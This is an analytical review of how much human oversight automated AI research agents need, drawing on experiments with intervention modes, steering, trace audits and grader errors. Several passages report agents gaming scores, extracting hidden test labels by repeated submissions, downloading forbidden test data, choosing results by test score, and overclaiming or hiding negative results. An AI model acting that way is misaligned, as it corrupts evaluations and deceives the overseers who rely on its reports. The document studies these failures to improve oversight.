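| Verification framework, by Eigner and colleagues | At four points before and after an automatic run | A trial of the tools on two claims, without the audit or the human decisions |
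| Tiered review, by Mo | When a trigger fires, with the depth depending on the stakes | A proposal |
| ProofAgent Harness, by Bousetouane | Before the run, with optional review of flagged cases | Experiments on the graders, not on the human role |
| SmartPause, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues | When uncertainty passes a threshold that depends on past overrides | A test combined with six fixed review points, using scripted interventions |

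SmartPause is part of AutoResearchClaw, which divides a research project into 23 stages. The system estimates its uncertainty at each stage and pauses for the researcher if the estimate is above a threshold. It then adjusts the threshold based on her decisions. For example, it pauses more often during experiment design if she often overrides it there, and less often for literature summaries if she nearly always approves them.

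This is a sensible way to save time if her approvals are careful. But the override rate depends on her catch rate as well as on the agent's error rate. Suppose 20% of the experiment designs are wrong and she catches 30% of those errors, while 6% of the literature summaries are wrong and she catches every error. Her override rate is 6% at both stages, although 14% of the designs go ahead with an error and none of the summaries do. A tired reviewer who approves everything would make the pauses rarer, leaving fewer chances to discover the problem.

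Liu, Qiu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately. It ran only in the mode that also had six fixed review points, and the interventions came from a script rather than live researchers. We can't tell from that mode's good results how much SmartPause contributed, or how it would respond to a busy or bored person.

### A worked example

Bloom, Anthropic's evaluation tool from the background section, is a good test of the five questions. Suppose a researcher uses it to measure how often 16 models affirm a user's delusions, with 4,800 transcripts in all.

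Bloom's first agent has to expand the researcher's short description into a fuller account. Suppose a user announces that he has disproved relativity, and the model calls this an interesting idea and asks to see his equations. The researcher may have a firm view on whether this flatters a delusion, but the agent can't infer it from a two-sentence description. If the agent guesses wrong and the later steps rely on its account, the scenarios and scores will be consistent with each other but measure the wrong thing. She could catch the error by reading the account, which might take fifteen minutes, whereas reading all 4,800 transcripts at five minutes each would take 400 hours.

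| Step | What software can check | Cost of finding a mistake late | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the description | Very little, because the researcher's intention is missing | Repeat the whole evaluation | Review |
| Write the scenarios | Duplicates and missing details | Repeat the affected conversations and scores | Review the first batch, then sample |
| Play out the conversations | Crashes, empty replies and broken tools | Rerun the affected conversations | Automate, and pause if something looks unusual |
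| Score the transcripts | Whether a second grader agrees | Rescore the saved transcripts | Sample |
| Calculate the averages | The full calculation | Seconds of computing | Automate |
| Write the report | Whether its numbers match the scores | A public correction, or a bad decision based on the report | Automate the number check, review the conclusions |

Scoring is the hardest step to decide on. No program can confirm that a transcript deserves a 7, and the elicitation rate counts transcripts scored 7 or higher, so a small bias near that threshold could change the rate a lot. But rescoring saved transcripts takes little effort, so I would have a reviewer read a random sample, plus extra transcripts scored near 7 and those where two graders disagree, rather than approve every score. The random sample matters because a grader, like the customer-support agent, can be confidently wrong. The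 number of transcripts she needs to read depends on the error rate she will accept.

These decisions depend on the setting. When Bloom simulates the tools a model uses, a bad action has no outside effect. With real tools, a model might send an email or delete a file, so a person should approve its permissions before the run. If a company plans to use the results to decide whether to release a model, a person should also read the scores much more closely than in an exploratory study.

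### Whether fixed gates are worth their cost

A gate takes up the reviewer's time, but waiting for the reviewer can take longer than the review itself. Suppose a pipeline needs three hours of computing, stops at five gates, and waits an average of four hours for an answer at each. It will take 23 hours, even if every decision takes only a minute. Mo accepts that tiered review could create bureaucratic bottlenecks. Research teams under pressure will be tempted to approve steps quickly, which reduces the delay but removes the benefit of the review.

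Lin and Yeh describe their gates as a way to build trust in answers to new questions, and concede that nobody has shown that the gates improve quality. They cite otto-SR, a more fully automated system that reproduced 12 published medical reviews. It found 96.7% of the relevant studies at screening and extracted data with 93.1% accuracy. These results aren't conclusive, because they come from a preprint that used a language model as the judge, but they do mean that anyone who assumes adding a person must help should provide evidence.

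A reviewer can make results worse by changing correct work. If a step is wrong a fraction p of the time, and a reviewer correctly fixes a fraction c of its errors but spoils a fraction w of its correct outputs, then reviewing everything reduces errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × w.

If 5% of a step's outputs contain errors (p) and the reviewer corrects 80% of those (c), she removes errors from 4% of the outputs. If she also spoils 5% of the correct ones, she adds errors to 4.75%, and the step would have been more accurate without her. The more accurate the agents become, the more careful a reviewer has to be to improve on them. AutoResearchClaw compared intervention modes and found that approval at every stage did worse than help at a few chosen points, which also counts against requiring approval at every step.

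The argument for keeping some fixed gates is that no tool will flag a misreading that all the tools share. Eigner and colleagues give the example of a translation that turns "odd" into "prime". The formal statement still compiles, and a proof checker can correctly accept a proof of the wrong claim. Using several tools may not help much, because in Eigner and colleagues' own system the same AI prepares the input for all of them and can repeat its misreading each time. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, likewise warn that agents built on the same model and reading the same sources can reach a false consensus. A trigger that calls in a person only when there is disagreement, a drop in confidence or unusual output might then never fire.

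I find this convincing for the points where a person compares the system's interpretation with what she meant. It doesn't justify having her approve file formats or stopping the loop at every stage. It also depends on her noticing a misreading, but the same AI writes the plain-language restatement she reads and may hide the same mistake there. Eigner and colleagues have not yet measured how often their framework finds misreadings or how much time it saves.

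A concrete test is safer than a restatement. Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one condition or piece of data and running the check again. If the result stays the same when the change should have mattered, the check was not using that information. In the delusion study, the researcher could write two versions of the conversation about relativity. In one, the model politely asks for the equations, and in the other, it declares the user a genius. If she thinks only the second is flattery but the judge gives both an 8, she has found the misreading before running the other 4,800 conversations.

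## Experiments that varied or removed human input

Testing whether a review point helps requires running the same project with and without it and comparing the results. Most of the frameworks in the previous section haven't been tested this way. Two groups have come close, one with AutoResearchClaw and the other with a system called DiscoveryAgent. Two more let agents work largely alone for several days, one on a problem with a numerical score and the other on questions whose answers only an expert could judge.

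### Seven patterns of intervention on ten topics

Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw on ten machine learning topics in seven modes. The modes differed in which of the system's 23 stages received guidance. Each run was supposed to turn a research idea into a finished paper. Papers received a quality score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance.

| Mode | Where guidance entered | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, of valid papers | Accepted, of ten topics |
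|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8/10 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10/10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| CoPilot | The Gate-Only stages plus hypotheses, result analysis and drafting | 8/10 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7/10 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10/10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
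| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8/10 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, drafting, final quality check | 6/10 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

The published acceptance rates leave out runs that failed to produce a valid paper, so the last column counts all ten topics. CoPilot still leads, with seven accepted papers. Post-Experiment had three and Full-Auto had two, a smaller relative gap than between their published rates of 50% and 25%.

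Of the 13 failed runs, 11 stopped because the system does not draft a paper when its experiments produce no usable measurements. The causes included missing software, datasets that would not load, and designs too large for the time available. Guidance given after the experiment can't fix these problems, which may be why Post-Experiment had the most failures. Earlier guidance can fix them, and on one topic it cut a plan from 240 combinations of settings to 60. But it does little to keep a paper's later claims in line with its results, and Pre-Experiment also ended with three acceptances. Gate-Only also intervened at three stages, but it covered both the beginning and end of the project and had five acceptances.

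Liu and colleagues conclude that human help at a few well-chosen points works better than either full autonomy or approval of every step. The comparison with full autonomy has better support. If CoPilot and Full-Auto were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the observed seven acceptances to two would occur about 7% of the time with ten topics each. For CoPilot and Step-by-Step, a gap at least as wide as the observed seven to five would occur about 65% of the time. The quality scores separate the modes more clearly. On matched topics, CoPilot averaged 3.21 points more than Full-Auto and 2.16 more than Step-by-Step.

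The gap between CoPilot and Step-by-Step is also hard to explain. The expert's advice came from a script, and each mode received the same advice at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covered every stage, so it should have received all the advice CoPilot did at its six stages, plus approvals at nearly all the others. Liu and colleagues say those approvals "add noise without information". A tired reviewer might spoil correct work, but it is hard to see how scripted approvals could lower the score by two points. CoPilot also had SmartPause, which may have added advice, and some of the gap may be due to chance.

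Scores in these runs depend partly on luck. In a separate test on the same topics, Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times per topic and kept the best result. The mean score was 5.62, compared with 4.03 for single runs. Repeated attempts without human guidance therefore had a higher mean than every mode except CoPilot. This comparison favors Full-Auto because the other modes had only one attempt each. However, each run costs $3 to $15 in model fees, so two more attempts may cost less than an hour of an expert's time.

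It is also unclear how much expert time CoPilot would need. The results table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. Extra pauses or repeated stages might explain the difference.

There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Liu and colleagues name only one scorer for complete papers, the pipeline's own quality check at stage 20. CoPilot's script intervened at that stage, and in at least one run it added an instruction to keep claims within the logged results, which the quality check also rewards. Some of CoPilot's lead may therefore come from advice on how to pass the check. A good score also did not rule out invented data. When Liu and colleagues removed the software that traces numbers to measurements, acceptances in the best-of-three test rose from three to five, but a manual inspection found that three of the five accepted papers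 contained values absent from every measurement record.

A larger experiment, with about 93 papers per mode, could settle much of this. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 70%. The model fees would be at most about $1,400 per mode. Paying experts to read the papers, without telling them which mode produced each one, would cost far more.

### What the guidance changed

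One of the ten topics shows in more detail how the guidance helped. The question was which form of cross-validation, a way of estimating how a model will perform on new data, works best with small samples. An unguided run on this topic, described in the previous section, gave zero bias and zero variance for all eight methods.

The number check passed that paper because it only compares each number in the draft with the stored measurements for the same condition. It doesn't check whether the numbers answer the question, and eight identical results can't show which method is best.

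In CoPilot mode, the system received scripted instructions to check that the methods gave different results, ensure the slowest one fitted the time limit, and claim nothing that the logs didn't contain. The new paper compared nine procedures that did differ, and it scored 8.0 instead of 4.0. However, the first instruction targeted the exact fault in the unguided run, whose methods had given identical results. A live reviewer would have had to notice this or think of the check herself. A rule that stopped the run whenever the software flagged identical conditions might have worked as well.

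Liu and colleagues also compared CoPilot with Full-Auto on 25 topics, judging the experiments instead of full papers. Two AI reviewers scored each experiment against a detailed marking scheme. Human guidance raised the overall score from 0.596 with Full-Auto to 0.648 with CoPilot. The mark for analysing results rose most, from 0.442 to 0.523, while the mark for running the code rose only from 0.562 to 0.578.

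*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) compares runs steered by a live scientist with autonomous runs. The system works in rounds and tests one hypothesis in each. In a steered run, the scientist reads the accumulated findings between rounds and then selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. In an autonomous run, the system proceeds with the hypothesis it generated.

In both runs, the system had to predict how changing a protein's amino acids affects its function, using 217 sets of laboratory measurements. The score was the median rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations the system had not seen. The steered run scored 0.551 and the autonomous run 0.531. The steered run did better on 134 of the 217 datasets, which is more than chance variation across datasets would explain.

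The scientist, who had experience in protein modelling, steered the system to learn directly from measured mutation effects, whereas the autonomous run combined the outputs of existing models. But the steered run also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write and run code for most of its rounds, while the autonomous run used Sonnet 4.6 throughout. When Queen and colleagues switched a simpler coding agent from Sonnet to Opus, its score rose from 0.505 to 0.530. That gain is not statistically reliable, but it is larger than the 0.020 gap attributed to steering. Queen and colleagues accept that they can't credit the improvement to the scientist alone.

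The autonomous run ranked third among 113 methods, one place behind the run steered by the scientist. The scientist's interventions in ten rounds produced, at most, a small improvement. On this kind of task, with a fixed test and a score that everyone accepts, a team would lose little by letting the system choose the hypotheses.

### Agents with a score to improve

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2026) describes nine Claude agents working in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem the researchers chose partly because it has a clear score. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To simulate this, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong, and measure how much of the strong model's ability they can still bring out.

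They measure this as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents' best PGR was 0.97, after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% by learning from correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

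However, the people tuned known methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code for those methods and could invent new ones, read each other's findings, and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can search for a better method when they have a score, but weaker evidence that they would beat researchers who had the same freedom and several hundred hours.

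People still contributed a great deal before the agents began. They chose the problem, the score and the models, built the datasets, and tried to remove shortcuts. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level so that an agent couldn't predict the label from difficulty alone.

One experiment tested whether nine agents did better when humans gave each of them a different, loosely described research direction. Agents with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score than agents without them, which soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own predictions. But in smaller development runs, agents given more detailed instructions, which made them follow a fixed sequence of planning, testing and training, did worse than agents free to choose their own steps.

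Wen and colleagues also found that agents gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some picked the random starting points that happened to score best and built the next round of training on them. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let it predict labels without improving the strong model. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

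Agents also extracted hidden test labels from the scoring service. An agent would submit its predictions, change its answer to one uncertain example, and submit again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same method.

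The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents received repeated feedback on the test data it comes from. Wen and colleagues regard those data as closer to a practice set than a final exam. Testing on harder or differently sourced examples isn't a complete safeguard either, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on such examples. As a stricter check, Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chatbot task to the mathematics and coding datasets. The best method worked on both, which suggests that the agents had found a real improvement. The second worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

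Wen and colleagues then tried one of the stronger methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved performance by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that the signal they got from the model was too weak, and they had tried only one simple way of asking it for a preference. Still, a company relying on the method's original score would have expected a much larger improvement.

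Queen and colleagues had a similar problem. An earlier version of their autonomous protein run had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to. They discovered this by examining the trace with an AI auditing tool, then blocked the sources and reran the later rounds from the state saved after round five. They excluded another system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. In both studies, the scores could be meaningfully compared only because someone had checked how the agents obtained them.

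### Agents with an open question

Many research questions have no scoring system to submit an answer to. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review its answer. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent could not find the answer online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

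The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The question in the first was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by editing the model's internal weights. The task in the second was to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for computing, and web access.

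People wrote the questions and set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches. During the runs, they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing.

The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. They objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The agent working on the detector had tested several signals inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

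Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the research team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The logs show how reasonable starting ideas led to poor papers. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas early, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded all six approaches it considered in the first 14 hours, with more than a hundred hours left.

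Neither agent started over, although both had reason to. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in about fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer that had reviewed the early drafts favorably.

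Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the paid reviewing service it was instructed to use.

The papers failed mainly because of poor research decisions, which checking each number against its source would not have fixed. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The logs contained no evidence that the agents faked results to make a better story.

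Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues released reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation.

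They also repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, fixing one of the first agent's faults. It still made no new contribution, and it used up its whole model budget in just over two days. The failures therefore weren't limited to one model or one piece of software, although a newer model might do better.

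Another limitation is that Kirgis and colleagues did not include a run in which a person advised the agent as it worked. They showed that these agents failed when they worked nearly alone, but not how much human input would have been enough.

An economist who steered DiscoveryAgent on an open question about home insurance costs had to keep correcting it between rounds because it drifted from describing the data to making claims about causes. A computational biologist who steered it on another open question found that it carried out well-defined analyses competently but that its hypotheses needed substantial editing. An audit after the biology project found an error that the steering had missed. The system had grouped genes as relatives because their names began with the same letters, which invalidated one round's conclusion.

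### Whether a trusted score explains the difference

These experiments suggest that agents can work alone when people already have a score they trust, but do badly when judging the result is part of the task. For example, DiscoveryAgent, without steering, built a classifier for variable stars with 86.2% accuracy, averaged across star types, compared with 83.6% for models based on features that experts had designed. The test data and the score were fixed before it started. By contrast, nobody could have given the agents behind the rejected papers a score that measured whether they had answered the question.

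Reviewers have, however, accepted papers from largely autonomous systems. One of three manuscripts from AI Scientist-v2, a later version of Sakana AI's system, passed the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. A system called Zochi had a paper accepted at the main conference of a language research association, though people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues reply that conference review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. These acceptances are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear, but they still count, because some open questions may be easy enough for current agents.

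The detector project is a harder case because it had measurements but still lacked a score that anyone should trust. The agent's best method scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent could calculate both figures, but it had to decide which kind of data would make a fair test, and it relied too heavily on the artificial kind. Wen and colleagues had made the equivalent decision for their agents by building the datasets and choosing the score.

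OpenAI's success rates don't fully fit the pattern either. Its agents succeeded unaided far more often when monitoring training runs than when writing inference code, even though software can test code automatically. Difficulty matters as well as ease of checking, because a reliable test can detect an agent's failure but doesn't make the agent able to do the work.

The distinction still helps a team decide where to withdraw people. When agents are improving a score, nobody needs to approve each experiment, but someone should examine how the winning method got its result and test it on data the agents have never seen. When the question is open, a person may be most useful at the point where an agent is about to abandon a main hypothesis. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did this within hours, on weak evidence, and everything the agents wrote afterwards depended on that decision.

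More automated criticism might not be enough at that point, because those agents had already failed to act on repeated rejections from an AI reviewer. Turning the reviewer's verdict into a score for agents to improve would also be risky, given what Wen and colleagues' agents did with their score. DiscoveryAgent lets a scientist step in between hypotheses, but Queen and colleagues had no unsteered versions of their open-ended projects for comparison. None of these four experiments tested whether a live expert could have saved a project by stepping in when an agent was about to give up on a good idea.

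## What reviewers miss when they see only the report or the score

An expert can rescue a failing project only if she can tell it is failing, and that depends on what she gets to read. Most readers of automated research see an aggregate report, such as a finished paper or an average score, which leaves out the individual cases and the trace (the full record of an agent's logs, code, intermediate results and messages). Several groups have measured how many errors reviewers find with and without the trace.

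### Four faults that a paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four faults: choosing easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, picking a measure of success that makes the results look better, and running many experiments but reporting only the one with the best test result.

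Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept a row with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because they controlled the labels, they knew what an honest result would look like. In one test they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80% or 70%.

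Neither system trained on the test data. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% after using a small sample of the data or making up its own dataset. Its papers did not always mention the change. The flipped labels made these scores impossible, but a reader who didn't know about the flipping would have thought the method worked very well.

The same system preferred easy datasets when it could see how well earlier methods had done on them, taking 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not. Reviewers who see only a paper's results on four datasets cannot tell that the system passed over 16 others.

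Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting and found that test scores influenced which experiment The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory picked as their best. Researchers normally make this choice using validation data and keep the test data for a single final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments whose test scores agreed with their training and validation scores, then the same five with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never picked that candidate in the first case but picked it in 49% of trials in the second. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

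Careful reading can't reveal this fault. Suppose an agent tries 20 ways of filtering a model's training data, none of which helps, and tests each for an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one filter appears to help is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The agent writes up the filter that appeared to work and calculates its p-value correctly. Another agent that tried only that filter and got the same result could write exactly the same paper, with the same code for the published experiment, but its evidence would be much stronger. A reviewer needs the record of the other 19 runs to tell the two projects apart.

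Luo and colleagues then measured how well an auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor judged every project from the paper alone, and again from the paper, logs and code. Its accuracy was 51% with only the paper, about chance, and 74% with the logs and code added. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty projects it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. For selective reporting, it caught 32% of the faulty projects from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects in both cases.

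The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the experiment measures the effect of missing information and not the limits of human attention. A tired or trusting person might do worse with the same files. The experimental design also accounts for part of the gap. Some faults, such as leakage, were rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand to the code and the logs. They don't mention changing the papers, and if they didn't, no auditor could have found those faults there. The auditor also received the logs and code together, so the published results don't show which helped more.

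False alarms limit how a team could use such an auditor. Given all the files, it caught 78% of faulty projects but wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. In a batch of 100 papers, ten of them faulty, it would flag about eight of the faulty papers and 27 of the sound ones, so fewer than one flagged paper in four would have a fault. The flags are reliable enough for choosing which traces a person should read first, but not for rejecting a paper.

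### How many errors people find

The best human baseline comes from *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), a randomised trial of whether training improved reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers read three papers that contained nine major errors and five minor ones, all inserted deliberately. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

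*Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in other experiments with planted errors, no reviewer found every error and some found none. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

The *BMJ* reviewers could have found many of the errors, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, by reading the text. Errors in the analysis may leave no sign in the text. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that reviewers seldom get the data or the code, so they can't check the most important parts of the analysis, and that they wouldn't realistically have time to anyway.

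Queen and colleagues tested whether people could find this second kind of error in their DiscoveryAgent study. They had AI agents write a paper about an early stage of the autonomous protein project, then altered it so that it misrepresented the code or logs in 36 places. Language models proposed the alterations, and the researchers discarded those that were obvious or almost impossible to find in the time available. Eight people then had an hour each to look for errors. Four had the paper and the code, and could not use AI tools. The other four also had the trace and an audit agent, a language model that searches the trace and answers questions about it.

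People with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for people without it, which gives the headline figure of "14x". Queen and colleagues also report a ninefold difference in the share of reported findings that matched an inserted error. That share was 14 of 33 (42.4%) with the audit agent and one of 21 (4.8%) without it. The gap per person is wider because people with the audit agent also reported more findings, an average of 8.25 each compared with 5.25.

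Both ratios depend on the single error that the four people without the audit agent found between them. If they had found two, the 14x ratio would have been 7x. The direction of the result is believable, but eight people are too few to establish its size.

Even with the audit agent, people found on average only 3.50 of the 36 errors, or under 10%. If no two of them found the same error, the four together still missed 22. The people without the agent had the code and caught less than 1%, so giving a reviewer code that she has no time to read may add very little. A finding that matched no inserted error was not necessarily wrong, because AI agents wrote the original paper and it may have contained real mistakes that Queen and colleagues did not count.

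The two groups also differed in two ways, since one had both the trace and an AI assistant and the other had neither. A third group with an AI assistant but no trace would have shown how much each contributed.

Queen and colleagues tested how well an automated auditor finds false claims with and without a research system's trace. They took 50 claims from a system's final report, falsified 25 of them, and asked language models to find the false ones. For DiscoveryAgent, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 on the same claims with only the report. For two other research systems, the scores without a trace were 0.135 and 0.315.

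These low scores should be compared with the 0.67 that an auditor would have scored by calling all 50 claims false. The model could also answer "uncertain", which earned no credit, and it probably did so when it had no evidence that a claim was false. "Uncertain" is often the right answer for a reader who has only the report.

Auditors who had a trace also missed errors. One falsified claim, from a system called Kosmos, gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The relevant summary in the trace omitted the true figure and only pointed to another file that contained it. With a third system's trace, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the trace but scattered across several experiments.

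### What agents leave out of their reports

Planted errors measure what reviewers can find, but not how often agents make such errors unprompted. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from a test called AutoResearchEval. The test has 100 research tasks, built from published papers across seven scientific fields. For each task, an agent received the background and the unsolved problem, but not the published answer. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, producing 800 runs. An AI agent acting as judge then compared each report with the code, data and logs, and recorded which of 45 kinds of failure the report contained.

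| Failure | Share of runs | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a serious flaw in its own work but leaves the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% | The agent's review of its own report |
| The report overclaims and conceals negative results | 78.1% | Logs and result files |
| The conclusion does not follow from the method | 77.5% | Run files, and sometimes the report |
| The report describes a method that the code does not implement | 72.1% | Code |
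| The agent validates its result in a circular way or takes a similar shortcut | 69.0% | Code and data |
| The report makes a claim that no run supports | 60.5% | Full trace |

Three of these problems are usually invisible in the report. A description of a method reads the same whether or not the code follows it, a concealed negative result is by definition absent, and a claim with no run behind it can look like any other. Fei and colleagues point out that the agent had usually created the contradicting file itself but never compared it with the report.

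In the most common failure, by contrast, the agent does write the problem down. In one run, an agent tried to forecast how much heating and cooling a building would need. Its abstract opened by reporting that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and explained less than 8% of the variation in the data. When the agent reviewed its own work, it called the finding "uninterpretable", but it neither retrained the network nor changed the abstract. Someone who read only the abstract would not have known about the problem.

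The reliability of these rates depends on the judge. Fei and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 50 runs. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 on individual kinds of failure and 0.83 on four broader groups of causes. A language model that received only the transcript, in a single call, reached 0.53 and 0.62. Access to the files probably explains part of the difference, but the better judge also had a detailed marking scheme and could run code.

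The judge found 81% of the failures the experts marked, and 85% of its marks were correct. Its misses and false marks nearly cancelled out, so its total for those 50 runs was about 5% below the experts' total. Its rate for any one kind of failure could be much further off, and Fei and colleagues did not publish agreement for each kind. They also refined their definitions on the same 50 runs, so agreement may be lower on new runs.

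Stronger models seem to invent fewer results. The judge found invented results in three of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. This agrees with Kirgis and colleagues, who found no sign that agents running Opus 4.8 had faked results to improve their papers. But Fei and colleagues found that unsupported claims, such as describing a method the code didn't implement, were about as common in the best systems as in the others. A team that switches to a better model can therefore expect fewer invented results, but it still has to compare the report with the code.

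Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs on other tasks, mostly questions that required searching the web or using software. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample has no successful ones. Some successful runs may contain just as many ignored contradictions, so a reviewer can use a contradiction in a trace to decide where to look, but can't conclude from it alone that the result is wrong.

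### How an average can hide a broken grader

An evaluation score leaves out even more than a paper does. Suppose an agent attempts 100 coding tasks and solves 60 of them. A working grader gives it 60%. Then someone updates the tests. The grader now rejects 12 of the 60 correct solutions because they use an unexpected function name, and accepts 12 of the 40 wrong ones because it counts a crashed test as a pass. The score is still 60%, although 24 of the 100 grades are wrong.

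In general, if the agent truly solves a fraction t of the tasks, and the grader accepts a fraction a of correct solutions and a fraction b of wrong ones, then

score = t × a + (1 − t) × b.

Here a is 0.8 and b is 0.3. If a new agent truly solves 80 of the tasks, its score will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70%. The score has risen by only 10 points, although the agent has improved by 20. A team with enough human labels can correct the average score for such errors, but it first has to suspect that they exist. Reading individual cases is a quick way to find out. A person who can recognise a wrong grade has a 94% chance of finding at least one by checking ten random solutions against their grades.

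Real benchmarks have had both kinds of error. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem, then runs tests to decide whether the model's fix works. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower the score and remembered answers raise it, so a reviewer could not detect either problem from the average alone.

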